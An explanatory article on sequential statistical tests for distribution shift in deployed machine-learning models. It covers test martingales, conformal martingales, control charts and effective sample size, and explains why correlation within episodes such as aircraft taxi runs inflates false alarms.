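# Sequential tests for distribution shift when observations within an episode are correlated

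## What does a sequential test for distribution shift do?

A sequential test for distribution shift checks, each time new data arrive, whether the data still come from the same distribution as before. Its main users are people who run machine-learning models. A model's measured accuracy holds for data that resemble the sample it learned from, but if the lighting changes or a sensor ages, that figure no longer applies. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) argue that every trained model should come with such a test, so that an alarm can prompt the operator to retrain it.

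A sequential test for distribution shift checks whether new data differ from old data and gives a result after every new item, possibly for years. A one-off test compares one batch of old data with one batch of new data and gives a single result. The difficulty with a sequential test is checking so often without raising false alarms.

### An aircraft on a runway

In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) studied a simulated autonomous aircraft that steers by camera as it taxis down a runway. The aircraft makes many taxi runs, each yielding about 30 images. Each image is an *observation*, one measurement in the stream. Each taxi run is an *episode*, a bounded series of successive observations. An episode could also be a patient's hospital stay or a single task for a software agent.

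A *distribution shift* is a change in the distribution from which episodes come, for example when evening light replaces morning light or somebody knocks the camera askew. One strange episode is not a shift, because the old distribution also produces rare events. Luo and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell a rare event from a shift without several samples. The test compares new episodes with *reference episodes*, which are past episodes that the operator assumes are free of shift.

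An *alarm* is the test's signal that a shift has happened. Two quantities describe how prone a test is to false alarms. The *false-alarm probability* is the chance of an alarm when nothing has shifted, either at any time or within a stated number of episodes. The *average run length* is the expected time to the first alarm when nothing has shifted ("run" here means the stretch before that alarm). A long average run length does not imply a low probability of ever raising a false alarm. If nothing shifts, a test with an average run length of 1,000 episodes is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, whereas a test with a 99% chance of never raising one has an infinite average run length.

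The *detection delay* is the time from a real change to the alarm. If the camera is knocked just before run 201 and the alarm comes at the end of run 214, the delay is 14 episodes, or about 420 images. No useful test can guarantee a short delay for every shift, because a shift can be arbitrarily small.

### Why a repeated 5% test fails

An ordinary significance test produces a p-value, which is the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as the observed data if nothing has changed. An analyst who concludes that something has changed whenever the p-value is below 0.05 will be wrong 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The obvious way to monitor for shift is to recompute this p-value after every taxi run, using all the data so far, and raise an alarm the first time it falls below 0.05.

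Medical statisticians worked out long ago what happens next. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated the chance of at least one "significant" result when two treatments are in truth equally good and the trial's organisers test the accumulating data at the 5% level again and again:

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
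| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| without end | 100% |

Ten independent tests would give 40%, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. The real figure is lower because successive tests share most of their data. But the false rejection rate keeps rising for as long as testing continues, because new data eventually outweigh the old, and each tenfold increase in data gives the test statistic a largely fresh chance to cross the threshold. In Pocock's figures, about 22% of trials with no false rejection after 10 tests have one by the 100th, and about 25% of those still without one have one by the 1,000th. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the practice its old name, "sampling to a foregone conclusion". *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, found severe inflation of the false rejection rate even in simulated streams of 10,000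 observations.

The organisers of a clinical trial can correct for repeated looks at the data by deciding beforehand how many times they will look and using a stricter significance level each time. For ten looks, Pocock's level is 1.06%. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson's two-page note with first putting this in terms clinicians could use. The method doesn't carry over to a fleet of aircraft, because the monitoring has no planned end.

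Repeated testing inflates false positives even when the analyst has accounted for correlation. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which each respondent judges more than one profile, and used p-values that allow for the correlation among one person's answers. When the data were tested after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, false positives were still severely inflated. A monitor of taxi runs therefore has to account for both continual testing and the similarity of neighbouring images, because correcting for one does not correct for the other.

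### Exchangeable observations and exchangeable episodes

A test can bound false alarms only if "no shift" is defined precisely. The usual definition is that the observations are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a small example, which the runway can dress up. Take two images, each either dark (0) or bright (1), with these probabilities:

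- dark then dark, 1/8
- dark then bright, 3/8
- bright then dark, 3/8
- bright then bright, 1/8

Swapping the two images doesn't change the list, so they are exchangeable. They are not independent, because after a dark image the next is bright with probability 3/4. Exchangeability is therefore a weaker condition than independence. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack. For infinite streams, the two conditions are nearly equivalent. De Finetti's theorem shows that an infinite exchangeable stream behaves as if chance first picked a distribution and then drew every observation independently from it. Saha and Ramdas (2023) note in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* that nobody can tell from a single stream whether the observations are independent draws from one distribution or only exchangeable.

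Within a taxi run, by contrast, the probability of a sequence of images depends on their order. Suppose the first image is equally likely to be dark or bright, and each later image has a 90% chance of matching the brightness of the one before it. The sequence dark, dark, bright then has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 4.5%. The same images in the order dark, bright, dark have probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5%. The first order is nine times as likely as the second, even though the distribution has not shifted.

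Whole runs can still be exchangeable. If the weather, starting position and time of day of every run come from one distribution, then swapping today's run with last Tuesday's changes no probabilities, provided each run keeps its images in their original order. For two runs of three images, exchangeable observations would require all 720 orderings of the six images to have the same distribution, while exchangeable episodes require this of only two orderings, run A before run B and run B before run A. Exchangeability of episodes is therefore a much weaker assumption, and a far more plausible one in episodic settings.

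### A bet on which image is newer

Modern sequential tests replace repeated p-values with bets. The tester designs a game in which no bettor can expect to profit if there is no shift, but a good bettor can greatly increase their wealth if there is one. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, never bets more than their current wealth, and carries the winnings or losses into the next bet. Large wealth is evidence of a shift.

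The example game from here on comes from the recency-prediction monitor of Luo and colleagues. After each taxi run, the monitor draws one random image from the new run and one from a previously unused reference run. It shuffles the pair, and a classifier, in their case a small neural network, picks the image it rates as newer.

If the runs are exchangeable, the classifier is right with probability exactly one half, however good or bad it is. Given the two images without their labels, either is equally likely to be the new one. The classifier's pick depends only on the pair, so it is correct under exactly one of the two labellings. The game also requires the probability to stay at one half whatever the earlier guesses were, and it does because the reference run is fresh.

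Now the stakes. A right guess multiplies wealth by 2e/(1+e) = 1.462, where e is 2.718, and a wrong guess multiplies it by 2/(1+e) = 0.538. The average of the two factors is 1, so at even odds the game is fair. Put another way, the bettor lays 73.1% of the money on "right" and 26.9% on "wrong", and the winning stake doubles. After n runs with S right guesses, wealth is

e^S / (0.5 + 0.5e)^n.

Such a process, nonnegative, starting at 1 and fair at every step when there is no shift, is a *test martingale*.

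Ville's inequality, from 1939, turns wealth into a false-alarm guarantee. For any test martingale and any threshold c above 1,

P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c if there is no shift.

Suppose the bettor stops betting once their wealth reaches c. Because the game is fair, their expected wealth at any date is still 1. If q is the probability that they have reached c by that date, their expected wealth is at least q × c, so q cannot exceed 1/c. This bound holds for every date, so the probability of ever reaching c is also at most 1/c. With a threshold of 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, even if the operator checks after every run and never stops.

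Wealth that starts at 1 reaches 100 fastest with 13 right guesses in a row, which bring it to 139.6. Twelve bring it only to 95.4. Without a shift, the chance of opening with 13 right guesses is 1 in 8,192. Wealth can also reach 100 more slowly. After 20 runs, 17 right guesses leave it just short, at 99.3, and 18 bring it well above 100. The 1% covers all of these routes combined.

A right guess adds 0.380 to the logarithm of wealth and a wrong one subtracts 0.620, so wealth grows in the long run only if the classifier is right more than 62% of the time. If a real shift raises accuracy to only 60%, wealth still shrinks in the long run. Wealth takes about 16 or 17 runs to reach the threshold at 90% accuracy, and about 42 at 73.1%, the accuracy for which these stakes are ideal.

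When the distribution does not shift, the test's wealth shrinks. After 100 runs without a shift and 50 right guesses, about six millionths of the starting sum remains. Reaching 100 then takes 44 right guesses in a row, compared with 13 from the starting sum. Restarting rules such as CUSUM are designed to avoid that loss, but they give a weaker guarantee.

### Conformal test martingales

Each factor in the coin bet is an example of an *e-value*, a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when there is no shift. Without a shift, the chance of an e-value of 100 or more is therefore at most 1%. E-values are convenient because their running product is also an e-value, provided each factor has an expected value of at most 1 given everything that came before it. Vovk (2020), in *Testing randomness*, uses a scale from the statistician Harold Jeffreys to interpret such a product as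 evidence. Values from 1 to about 3 are hardly worth mentioning, values from 10 to about 32 are strong, and values above 100 are decisive.

An older construction uses finer information than the coin bet, which records only right or wrong. *Testing Exchangeability On-Line* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2003) introduced it, and Vovk and co-authors have developed it since. It takes its name from conformal prediction, a method for attaching error bounds to any model's predictions. For one image from each taxi run, it works as follows.

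1. **Score.** A fixed function gives every image a number for how unusual it looks, such as its distance from the nearest image in a separate training set.
2. **Rank.** The *conformal p-value* of the newest image is the number of scores above its own, plus a random fraction θ of the number equal to its own (itself included), all divided by the number of images so far.
3. **Bet.** Before seeing the p-value, the bettor chooses a payoff curve on the interval from 0 to 1 that is nowhere negative and encloses an area of exactly 1.
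4. **Multiply.** The height of the curve at the p-value multiplies the bettor's wealth.

Suppose the first four scores are 2.1, 0.8, 1.7 and 3.0, and the fifth is 2.5. One score is greater than 2.5 and one, the fifth itself, equals it, so the p-value is (1 + θ)/5, which is between 0.2 and 0.4. If θ is 0.35, the p-value is 0.27. Under exchangeability, the fifth score is equally likely to have any of the five ranks, so the p-value is equally likely to fall in any of five equal parts of the interval from 0 to 1. Because θ spreads it evenly within each part, the p-value is uniform. It is also independent of the earlier p-values, because the order of the first four scores does not help predict the fifth score's rank.

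A bettor who expects unusual images might choose the curve 1.5 − p, which multiplies wealth by 1.5 at p = 0, by 1.23 at p = 0.27 and by 0.5 at p = 1. The area under the curve is 1, so if the p-values are uniform, the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. The resulting wealth is a *conformal test martingale*, a test martingale formed by betting against conformal p-values being independent and uniform. Ville's inequality applies to it unchanged.

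Ranking the images discards information, but some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Saha and Ramdas cite a proof that if a bettor sees every observation in full, and the game must be fair under every exchangeable distribution at once, the bettor's wealth can only stay the same or fall. Betting on ranks avoids this problem because ranks behave the same way under every exchangeable distribution. Guessing the order within a pair avoids it for the same reason.

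The score and the curve have a very large effect on delay but none on the false-alarm guarantee. Vovk and colleagues tested a stream of 1,000 white wines followed by 1,000 red ones, with an alarm raised when wealth reached 100. When the score was a wine's distance from the nearest training example, the median delay was 29 red wines. With the signed error of a random forest that predicted wine quality, it was 70. With the absolute error of another predictor, a support vector regression, it was 720, and at least a quarter of the simulations produced no alarm.

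The curve can also miss some shifts. In *Betting on Moments*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) notes that straight-line curves like the one above respond only to changes in the average p-value. If p-values cluster near both ends of the interval but still average one half, a straight line earns nothing. The paper proposes higher-degree polynomials to catch such cases.

The wine experiment put each colour of wine in random order, so the observations before the change were exchangeable by construction. Data in their natural order may not be exchangeable. In *Testing randomness*, Vovk reports a conformal test martingale on 9,298 handwritten digits from a standard collection. Its wealth reached 4.7 × 10¹⁸ with the digits in their original order, but ended at 0.014 after a random shuffle. Vovk takes the first figure as a sign that a digit classifier would have needed retraining partway through, which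 may well be right. However, a shuffle removes any resemblance between neighbouring digits as well as any drift over time, so the comparison shows that order mattered but not which of the two made the wealth grow.

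## Why does correlation within an episode cause false alarms?

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) explains that a series can fail exchangeability in two separate ways, through distribution shift or through *temporal dependence*, in which earlier observations carry information about later ones. Either could have made wealth grow on the handwritten digits.

When an operator feeds every image from every taxi run into a test of exchangeability, images within a run will regularly be dependent, but the distribution will rarely shift. This dependence can cause false alarms in two ways. The test may correctly find that the images are not exchangeable, and the operator may mistake this for a shift. Or the bettor may win 30 times because of one chance event, which makes weak evidence look overwhelming.

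### A correct rejection that the operator misreads

In the earlier stream of dark and bright images, neighbouring images have a 90% chance of matching. The stream's distribution never shifts, but the images are not exchangeable, so a good test of exchangeability should reject the stream.

Saha and Ramdas built their test mainly to detect this kind of dependence. Their two main targets are the *Markov chain*, in which each observation depends on the one just before it, and the *first-order autoregression*, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous value plus new noise. They prove that the test is consistent, meaning that it is certain to reject such a stream eventually. This rejection is correct for a statistician testing whether the data are exchangeable, but it is a false alarm for an operator deciding whether to retrain a model, and a higher threshold only delays it.

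The dependence can also come from the model itself. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) studies models that produce the scores the test ranks and keep adapting while they run. It points out that conformal martingales assume exchangeable scores, but other betting processes can test other hypotheses.

### Thirty wins from one piece of luck

Now suppose the monitor uses all 30 images of a new run in the guessing game, pairing each with an image from the same reference run. The light differs from run to run but stays constant within a run, and the classifier always picks the darker image as the newer one. All 30 guesses are then right if the new run is darker than the reference run, and wrong if it is brighter. Without a shift, the two cases are equally likely.

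In the lucky case, wealth passes 100 at the 13th image and ends the run at 1.462³⁰, or about 89,000. In the unlucky case, it ends at about 8 billionths. The false-alarm probability is therefore at least 50%, although the operator expected at most 1%. If the monitor runs indefinitely, later lucky runs raise the probability to about 68%.

Imperfect correlation can also cause false alarms. Suppose the first guess is right with probability one half, and each later guess has a 90% chance of the same outcome as the one before. The chance that the first 13 guesses are all right is then 0.5 × 0.9¹², or 14%, compared with 1 in 8,192 for independent guesses. If the 90% falls to 73%, the chance is still 1.1%, which breaks the guarantee even without counting the other ways an alarm can occur.

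Pairing every image with a different reference run reduces false alarms, but not enough. The number of right guesses is then the number of reference runs that are brighter than the new run. Without a shift, the new run is equally likely to have any rank among the 31 runs, so every count from 0 to 30 is equally likely. Any count of 24 or more leaves wealth above 100, so the probability of a false alarm in the first run alone is at least 7/31, or 23%.

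Luo and colleagues explain that their method needs episodes because data from one episode may be so highly correlated that several unusual samples provide no more evidence of a shift than one. This is exactly true when the light is constant and there is one reference run. The new run then supplies the evidence of one coin toss, a factor of 1.462, but the monitor counts it 30 times. When the correlation is weaker, the 30 images provide as much evidence as some number of independent images between 1 and 30, called the effective sample size.

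### The bet that stops being fair

Ville's inequality requires every bet to be fair given everything that has happened so far. The first guess meets this condition but the second does not, because the second is certain to be right if the first was. Its expected factor is 1.462 if the first guess was right and 0.538 if the first was wrong.

Before the run starts, each guess taken alone still has a 50% chance of being right, so checking average accuracy over many runs would not reveal a problem. But wealth is the product of the returns on successive guesses, and correlation between the guesses raises the expected value of that product. The proof of Ville's inequality requires expected wealth to stay at 1, but here it is (1.462² + 0.538²)/2 = 1.21 after two guesses and about 44,500 after 30.

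In an appendix, Luo and colleagues state a lemma that wealth is a martingale whenever the guesses are exchangeable and each is right with probability one half. Thirty guesses that are either all right or all wrong, with equal probability, meet both conditions, since swapping them changes nothing, but the wealth is not a martingale. The proof is wrong because it averages over the classifier's possible accuracies without taking earlier guesses into account. In this example the accuracy is either 0% or 100%, and one right guess shows that it is 100%. The paper's experiments avoid this case because they take only one image from each run.

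### Neighbouring ranks resemble each other

Conformal p-values fail at the same step. The proof in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) that the bets are fair requires the next p-value to be uniform given the earlier ones. But images taken in the same light tend to look unusual to the same degree, so a low p-value, such as 0.08, is likely to be followed by another.

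A bettor who always uses the curve 1.5 − p profits from this only by luck. Suppose all 30 images in a run have the same p-value, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 if there is no shift. Wealth reaches 100 within the run if the curve's height is at least 1.166, because 1.166³⁰ is about 100. The curve is that high when p is below 0.334, so the chance of a false alarm in the first run is about one third.

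Vovk lets the bettor choose each betting curve after seeing all the earlier p-values. This is harmless under exchangeability, but under dependence the bettor can use the earlier p-values to predict where the next one is likely to fall, and so needs hardly any luck to win.

In *Conformal testing*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2021) tried adaptive bettors on Markov chains that never shift. One of the chains is the 90% stream described above. The score is the observation itself, 1 for bright and 0 for dark, so bright images get p-values in the lower part of the interval from 0 to 1 and dark images get p-values in the upper part. The dividing point is the share of bright images so far, which eventually settles near one half.

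Their simplest bettor checks which half of the interval the last p-value fell in and bets 90% of its money that the next one will fall in the same half, with the other 10% on the opposite half. A right guess multiplies wealth by 1.8 and a wrong one by 0.2. If the p-values were independent and uniform, these factors would average 1. On this stream the guess is right about 90% of the time, so the average factor is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.64. Once the share of bright images has settled, wealth typically grows about 44% per observation, so it multiplies by 100 within 13 observations, which is less than half a taxi run.

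On a harder stream, where the chance of a match is only 60%, the ideal factors are 1.2 and 0.8, and wealth typically grows by 2% per observation. It reaches 100 after about 230 observations and about 10⁸⁷ after 10,000. Vovk and colleagues found that a fuller Bayesian bettor came very close to the theoretical benchmark on these streams. The simple bettor usually did worse, especially on short samples of the 90% stream.

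How much a test gains from dependence varies with the betting strategy. The Simple Jumper, a more general betting strategy, performed poorly on the same streams. This poor performance would be an advantage in a shift monitor, but the advantage isn't guaranteed.

The recency classifier also adapts, because Luo and colleagues fine-tune it after every prediction and add the latest image to its stock of recent ones. If it received all 30 images of a run in turn, it could learn the run's lighting from the first few and recognise the rest by it, whether the run was dark or bright. The false-alarm probability could then rise well above 50%.

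### Control charts on autocorrelated data

Industrial statisticians met this problem long before anyone monitored machine-learning models. They use *control charts*, which track measurements from a production line and signal when a statistic crosses a limit. There are three common types:

- A *Shewhart chart* judges each measurement, or each batch, on its own.
- A *CUSUM chart* (for "cumulative sum") adds up deviations from a target, minus a small allowance each time, and restarts from zero whenever the total turns negative.
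- An *EWMA chart* (for "exponentially weighted moving average") follows a running average in which older measurements count for less and less.

The standard limits assume independent measurements, but measurements taken close together are often *autocorrelated*, meaning correlated with others in the same series. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, calculated how autocorrelation affects unadjusted charts. Each item in their example is either good or defective, and the long-run share of defects stays at 1%. The table gives the average number of items before a false alarm.

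| Correlation between neighbours | Shewhart, batches of 100 | CUSUM tuned to a 2.5% defect rate | CUSUM tuned to a 4% defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,135 | 29,249 | 29,051 |
| 0.05 | 16,957 | 18,465 | 15,784 |
| 0.10 | 11,200 | 12,661 | 9,972 |
| 0.20 | 6,000 | 6,988 | 5,108 |
| 0.30 | 3,763 | 4,427 | 3,168 |
| 0.50 | 1,925 | 2,271 | 1,663 |

Correlation makes defects come in clusters, and a cluster looks like a rise in the defect rate. A correlation of 0.10 raises the chance that the item after a defect is also defective from 1% to 10.9%. A correlation this small is easy to miss in practice, but it makes false alarms more than twice as frequent. At 0.50, they are 13 to 17 times as frequent. The effect is smaller when defects are rarer. With a defect rate of 0.1%, a comparable CUSUM chart averages 50,760 items before a false alarm at zero correlation, 24,649 at 0.10 and 7,226 at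 0.50.

The sign of the correlation matters because these charts add observations together. If two neighbouring measurements each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, their sum has variance 2(1 + ρ), which is 3 when ρ is 0.5, 2 when ρ is 0, and 1 when ρ is −0.5. Positive correlation makes the sum vary more than the limits allow for, while negative correlation makes successive deviations cancel. In a long first-order autoregression, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours triples the variance of the sum compared with uncorrelated observations, and −0.5 cuts it to a third.

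Johnson and Bagshaw worked out the consequences for CUSUM charts in a series of papers from 1974 onwards. They approximated the cumulative sum by a continuous random walk, as Byrd (1980), in *A Review of CUSUM Sequential Control Procedures*, describes. Without a shift, their formula for the average run length amounts to

(h/k) × (eᵃ − 1 − a)/a, where a = 2hk/V.

Here h is the alarm level, k is the allowance, and V is the variance that each observation adds to a long sum. With h = 5 and k = 0.5, in units of one observation's standard deviation, the formula gives an average run length of about 285 for independent data, 16 for a correlation of 0.5, and 2.2 million for a correlation of −0.5. These figures are rough because real charts move in discrete steps, but they show how strongly the average run length depends on V.

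The guessing game with fixed stakes behaves similarly. If right and wrong guesses alternated, each pair would multiply wealth by 1.462 × 0.538 = 0.79, and wealth would never reach 100. An adaptive bettor would notice the alternation and bet on it, so negative correlation does not prevent false alarms in a test that adapts its bets.

For an EWMA chart, the effect is larger when the average gives more weight to older measurements. Suppose the newest measurement gets a weight of 0.2 and neighbouring measurements have a correlation of 0.5. The average then has a standard deviation 53% larger than under independence, so limits meant to be at 3 standard deviations are actually at 1.96. The chance that the average is outside them at any given moment rises from 0.27% to about 5%.

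*EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) calculated run lengths for both charts and found that correlation can change them significantly. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* (1996) found that the average run length of a CUSUM variant falls as positive correlation rises. An earlier comparison, *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation*, calls the EWMA chart "quite robust to data correlation", but this refers to its ability to detect real shifts. A chart that detects real shifts well can still raise many false alarms.

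A Shewhart chart of single measurements is an exception, because correlation delays its first false alarm on average. *Computation of the Performance of Shewhart Control Charts* (Mulder, Morris and Martin, 2003) set the limits at 3 true standard deviations, which gives an average run length of 370 for independent data. Correlation of either sign made the average run length longer. The chart tests each measurement separately, so the share outside the limits stays at 0.27%. Correlation only bunches these outliers, and the first bunch tends to arrive later than the first of many scattered outliers would. The effect is small unless the correlation is strong. Restoring the average run length to 370 meant narrowing the limits to 2.98 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.5 and to 2.71 at 0.9.

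This exception requires the true standard deviation. Many users estimate it from the differences between neighbouring measurements, and positive correlation makes those differences too small. At a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is 71% of the true value. Limits set at 3 estimated standard deviations are then only 2.12 true standard deviations from the mean, and about 1 measurement in 30 falls outside them, compared with 1 in 370 under independence. An operator who judges normal variation in brightness from the images of a single taxi run makes the same mistake, because those images show almost none of the variation between runs.

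## How much evidence do correlated observations carry?

The *effective sample size* of a set of correlated observations is the number of independent observations that would estimate a mean as precisely as they do.

### Runs whose images share the same light

Suppose an image's brightness is the sum of two independent parts. One part is shared by every image in the run and comes from conditions such as the weather. The other varies separately for each image and comes from things like passing shadows. If brightness is scaled to have a total variance of 1 and the shared part has variance r, then the brightnesses of any two images from the same run have correlation r.

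Averaging m images of a run shrinks the variance of the individual part to (1 − r)/m but leaves the common part as it was. The variance of the run's mean is therefore

r + (1 − r)/m = (1 + (m − 1)r)/m.

For m independent images, the variance would be 1/m. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)r, so the effective sample size is the number of images divided by that factor. Survey statisticians call the factor the *design effect*, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to work by Kish in 1965. If runs differ in length, using the average length as m gives a reasonable approximation.

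With 30 images per run and r = 0.5, the divisor is 15.5, so 3,000 images from 100 runs count as about 194 independent images. Longer runs would hardly help, because the variance of a run's mean never falls below r, however large m gets. A run therefore can't count as more than 1/r = 2 independent images. A run of 10 images already counts as 1.82, and a run of 30 counts as 1.94.

Suppose an operator tests whether the mean brightness of those 3,000 images differs from a known reference value, using a two-sided z-test at the 5% level that treats the images as independent. The test rejects when the z-statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Because the images are correlated, the statistic's standard deviation is √15.5 = 3.94 instead of 1. Each limit is therefore only half a standard deviation from the centre, and the test rejects 62% of the time even when there is no shift.

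| Correlation r | Divisor | 3,000 images count as | False rejections at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 1.29 | 2,326 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 769 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 194 | 62% |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 72% |

Collecting more runs does not lower these rates, because the divisor depends only on r and on the length of a run.

Correlations of this size are common in evaluations of language models. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), models answered each of 120 prompts 20 times. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried as much evidence as 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, questions built from the same rule had a correlation between 0.87 and 0.91, so the whole benchmark carried as much evidence as about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation increased the margin of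 error on a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and the benchmark could no longer separate the three leading models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) cites real evaluations in which ignoring the groups made standard errors up to three times too small. When standard errors are three times too small, a test designed for a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 51%.

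Dividing the observation count to account for correlation is wrong for comparisons within a group. If two models answer the same prompts, the difficulty of each prompt affects both scores and largely cancels in the difference. *Who Gets Named* points out that dividing the count would then correct in the wrong direction. The same applies when comparing two cameras on one aircraft.

### Correlation that fades with distance

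In many episodes, neighbouring observations resemble each other more than distant ones do. Let ρₖ be the correlation between observations k steps apart. A series of n observations contains n − k such pairs, and each pair's covariance enters the variance of the sum twice. The divisor is therefore

1 + 2 × the sum of (1 − k/n)ρₖ over k = 1, …, n − 1.

In a first-order autoregression with coefficient f, ρₖ equals fᵏ, and for a long series the divisor is close to (1 + f)/(1 − f). At f = 0.9 the divisor is 19, so 1,000 steps count as about 53 independent ones. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) calls this divisor the autocorrelation time, the number of correlated samples equivalent to one independent sample.

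The long-series formula underestimates the evidence in short episodes. At f = 0.9, a run of 30 steps counts as 2.3 observations, but the formula gives 1.6. In the stream of dark and bright images, neighbours have a 90% chance of matching, so their correlation is 0.8, and a run of 30 counts as 3.9 observations. This count has no ceiling like the 1/r of the previous model, because the influence of any one image dies out and so a longer run keeps adding evidence.

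The effective sample size of a stream depends on the statistic being estimated. If the autoregression at f = 0.9 has normally distributed values, its 1,000 steps are equivalent to 53 independent observations for estimating the mean but 105 for estimating the variance, because squared deviations k steps apart have a correlation of f²ᵏ, compared with fᵏ for the values themselves.

### Estimating the divisor

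With many episodes of equal length m, the estimate is m times the variance of the episode means, divided by the variance of a single observation. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses this ratio for repeated judgments by language models. The ratio is correct for any pattern of correlation within an episode. The alternative is to estimate the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variance that lies between episodes, and use it as r in 1 + (m − 1)r.

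The precision of the estimated variance of episode means depends on the number of episodes. If the means are roughly normal, the estimate has a standard error of about 14% of the true variance with 100 episodes and 47% with 10.

The episodes used to estimate r must also come from one distribution. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error* and *Who Gets Named* both warn against pooling groups with different means, because the difference between the groups then gets counted as correlation within them. An operator who estimates r from old and new episodes together treats a real shift as ordinary variation between episodes, which raises the divisor and makes the shift harder to detect. The estimate should therefore use only the reference episodes.

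Estimating the divisor from a single long record is harder. If we estimate ρₖ at every lag k and sum the results, the estimated divisor comes out at practically zero, because deviations from a record's own mean add up to zero. The sum therefore has to stop at some lag. *Properties of the quantum vacuum in non-abelian gauge theories* (2026) explains, for physics simulations, that at long lags the noise in each estimate exceeds the correlation itself, but stopping early leaves out real correlation.

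*Batch means* avoid the sum by cutting the record into artificial episodes and applying the ratio above. The batches must be long compared with the time over which observations stay correlated. For the autoregression at f = 0.9, where the correct value is 19, batches of 30 steps give about 13.3 on average and batches of 100 give about 17.2, even if the record contains many batches.

Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia (2024), in *Implementing MCMC*, describe a correction that combines estimates from two batch lengths. Doubling the 100-step estimate of 17.2 and subtracting the 50-step estimate of 15.4 gives 19.0. A stronger version for highly correlated data is designed to overshoot, because underestimating the effective sample size is safer than overestimating it.

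Estimates of long-run variance tend to come out too low when correlation is positive. *Inference Optimal Long Run Variance Estimation with Lugsail Kernels* (Kurtz-Garcia and Flegal, 2026) gives several reasons. A finite record has no pairs of observations at lags longer than itself, the standard methods give reduced weight to the lags they do include, and subtracting the record's own mean removes variation slower than the record. The estimates are also skewed, so most of them fall below an average that is already too low. Tests that use these estimates therefore reject too often.

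### Electricity prices and flight delays

Much of the research on drift detectors does not deal with correlated observations. *CaDrift* (2026) tested three popular generators of artificial data streams and found no serial correlation in any of them. Real streams do have it, and Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, use a standard electricity dataset as their example of obvious temporal dependence.

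Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, measured the damage on that dataset, Elec2, which holds half-hourly electricity market records, and on Airlines, which covers 539,383 US flights. They trained one classifier on the first 10,000 Elec2 records and another on the first 50,000 flights, then froze both so that later changes in accuracy had to come from the data.

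Prati and de Faria's detector keeps two running averages, the share of positive records that the classifier gets right and the same share for negative records. It raises an alarm when the standardised differences between these averages and their values in a warm-up window are too large. They set the threshold on shuffled streams so that 5% of runs without a change produced an alarm. When they ran the detector on streams that kept the records of each class in their original order, it raised false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs.

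The correction based on effective sample size divides each z-statistic by the square root of an estimated divisor. When the divisor was estimated from the 600-step warm-up, 56% to 74% of runs still had a false alarm. On Elec2, 600 half-hourly records cover less than two weeks, so the estimate misses any slower variation.

A divisor estimated from the whole record did better but had a drawback. Prati and de Faria measured how often the detector caught a real change by scrambling the classifier's most important input features partway through the stream.

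| | Elec2 | Airlines |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, no rescaling | 99% | 73–78% |
| False alarms, divisor from the whole record | 22–25% | 45–51% |
| Changes caught, no rescaling | 91–97% | 91–95% |
| Changes caught, divisor from the whole record | 9–29% | 60–81% |

Without rescaling, the detector nearly always raises an alarm, so its high detection rates are little evidence that it can distinguish changed streams from unchanged ones. A live monitor could not match the false-alarm rates of the whole-record divisor, because that divisor uses data from after each test. Setting the threshold on unshuffled streams removed the false alarms, but the test then had almost no power to detect the scrambled features.

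Using only the correlation between neighbouring observations would also have given inaccurate divisors. On Elec2, the autoregressive formula with only the lag-one correlation gave divisors of 5.3 and 4.0 for the two averages, which were too low, since summing the correlations over 1,500 lags gave 20.8 and 13.3. On Airlines, the formula's divisors were slightly too high, at 3.1 and 2.4 compared with 2.4 and 1.6 from summing the correlations.

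Prati and de Faria conclude that dependence explains part of the false alarms and real drift in the records explains the rest, though they say they could not separate the two. This split depends on their choice to subtract a moving average over 1,001 records, which on Elec2 is at least three weeks of data, before estimating the whole-record divisor. Any slower movement therefore counted as drift. When they left the moving average in, false alarms and detections both fell nearly to zero. Read and Žliobaitė would not call a regular summer rise in temperature drift at all, since it is part of how the process normally behaves. With one record and no repeated episodes, it is impossible to tell from the data which slow movements are normal. An operator with 100 comparable reference episodes can see this directly in the spread of the episode means.

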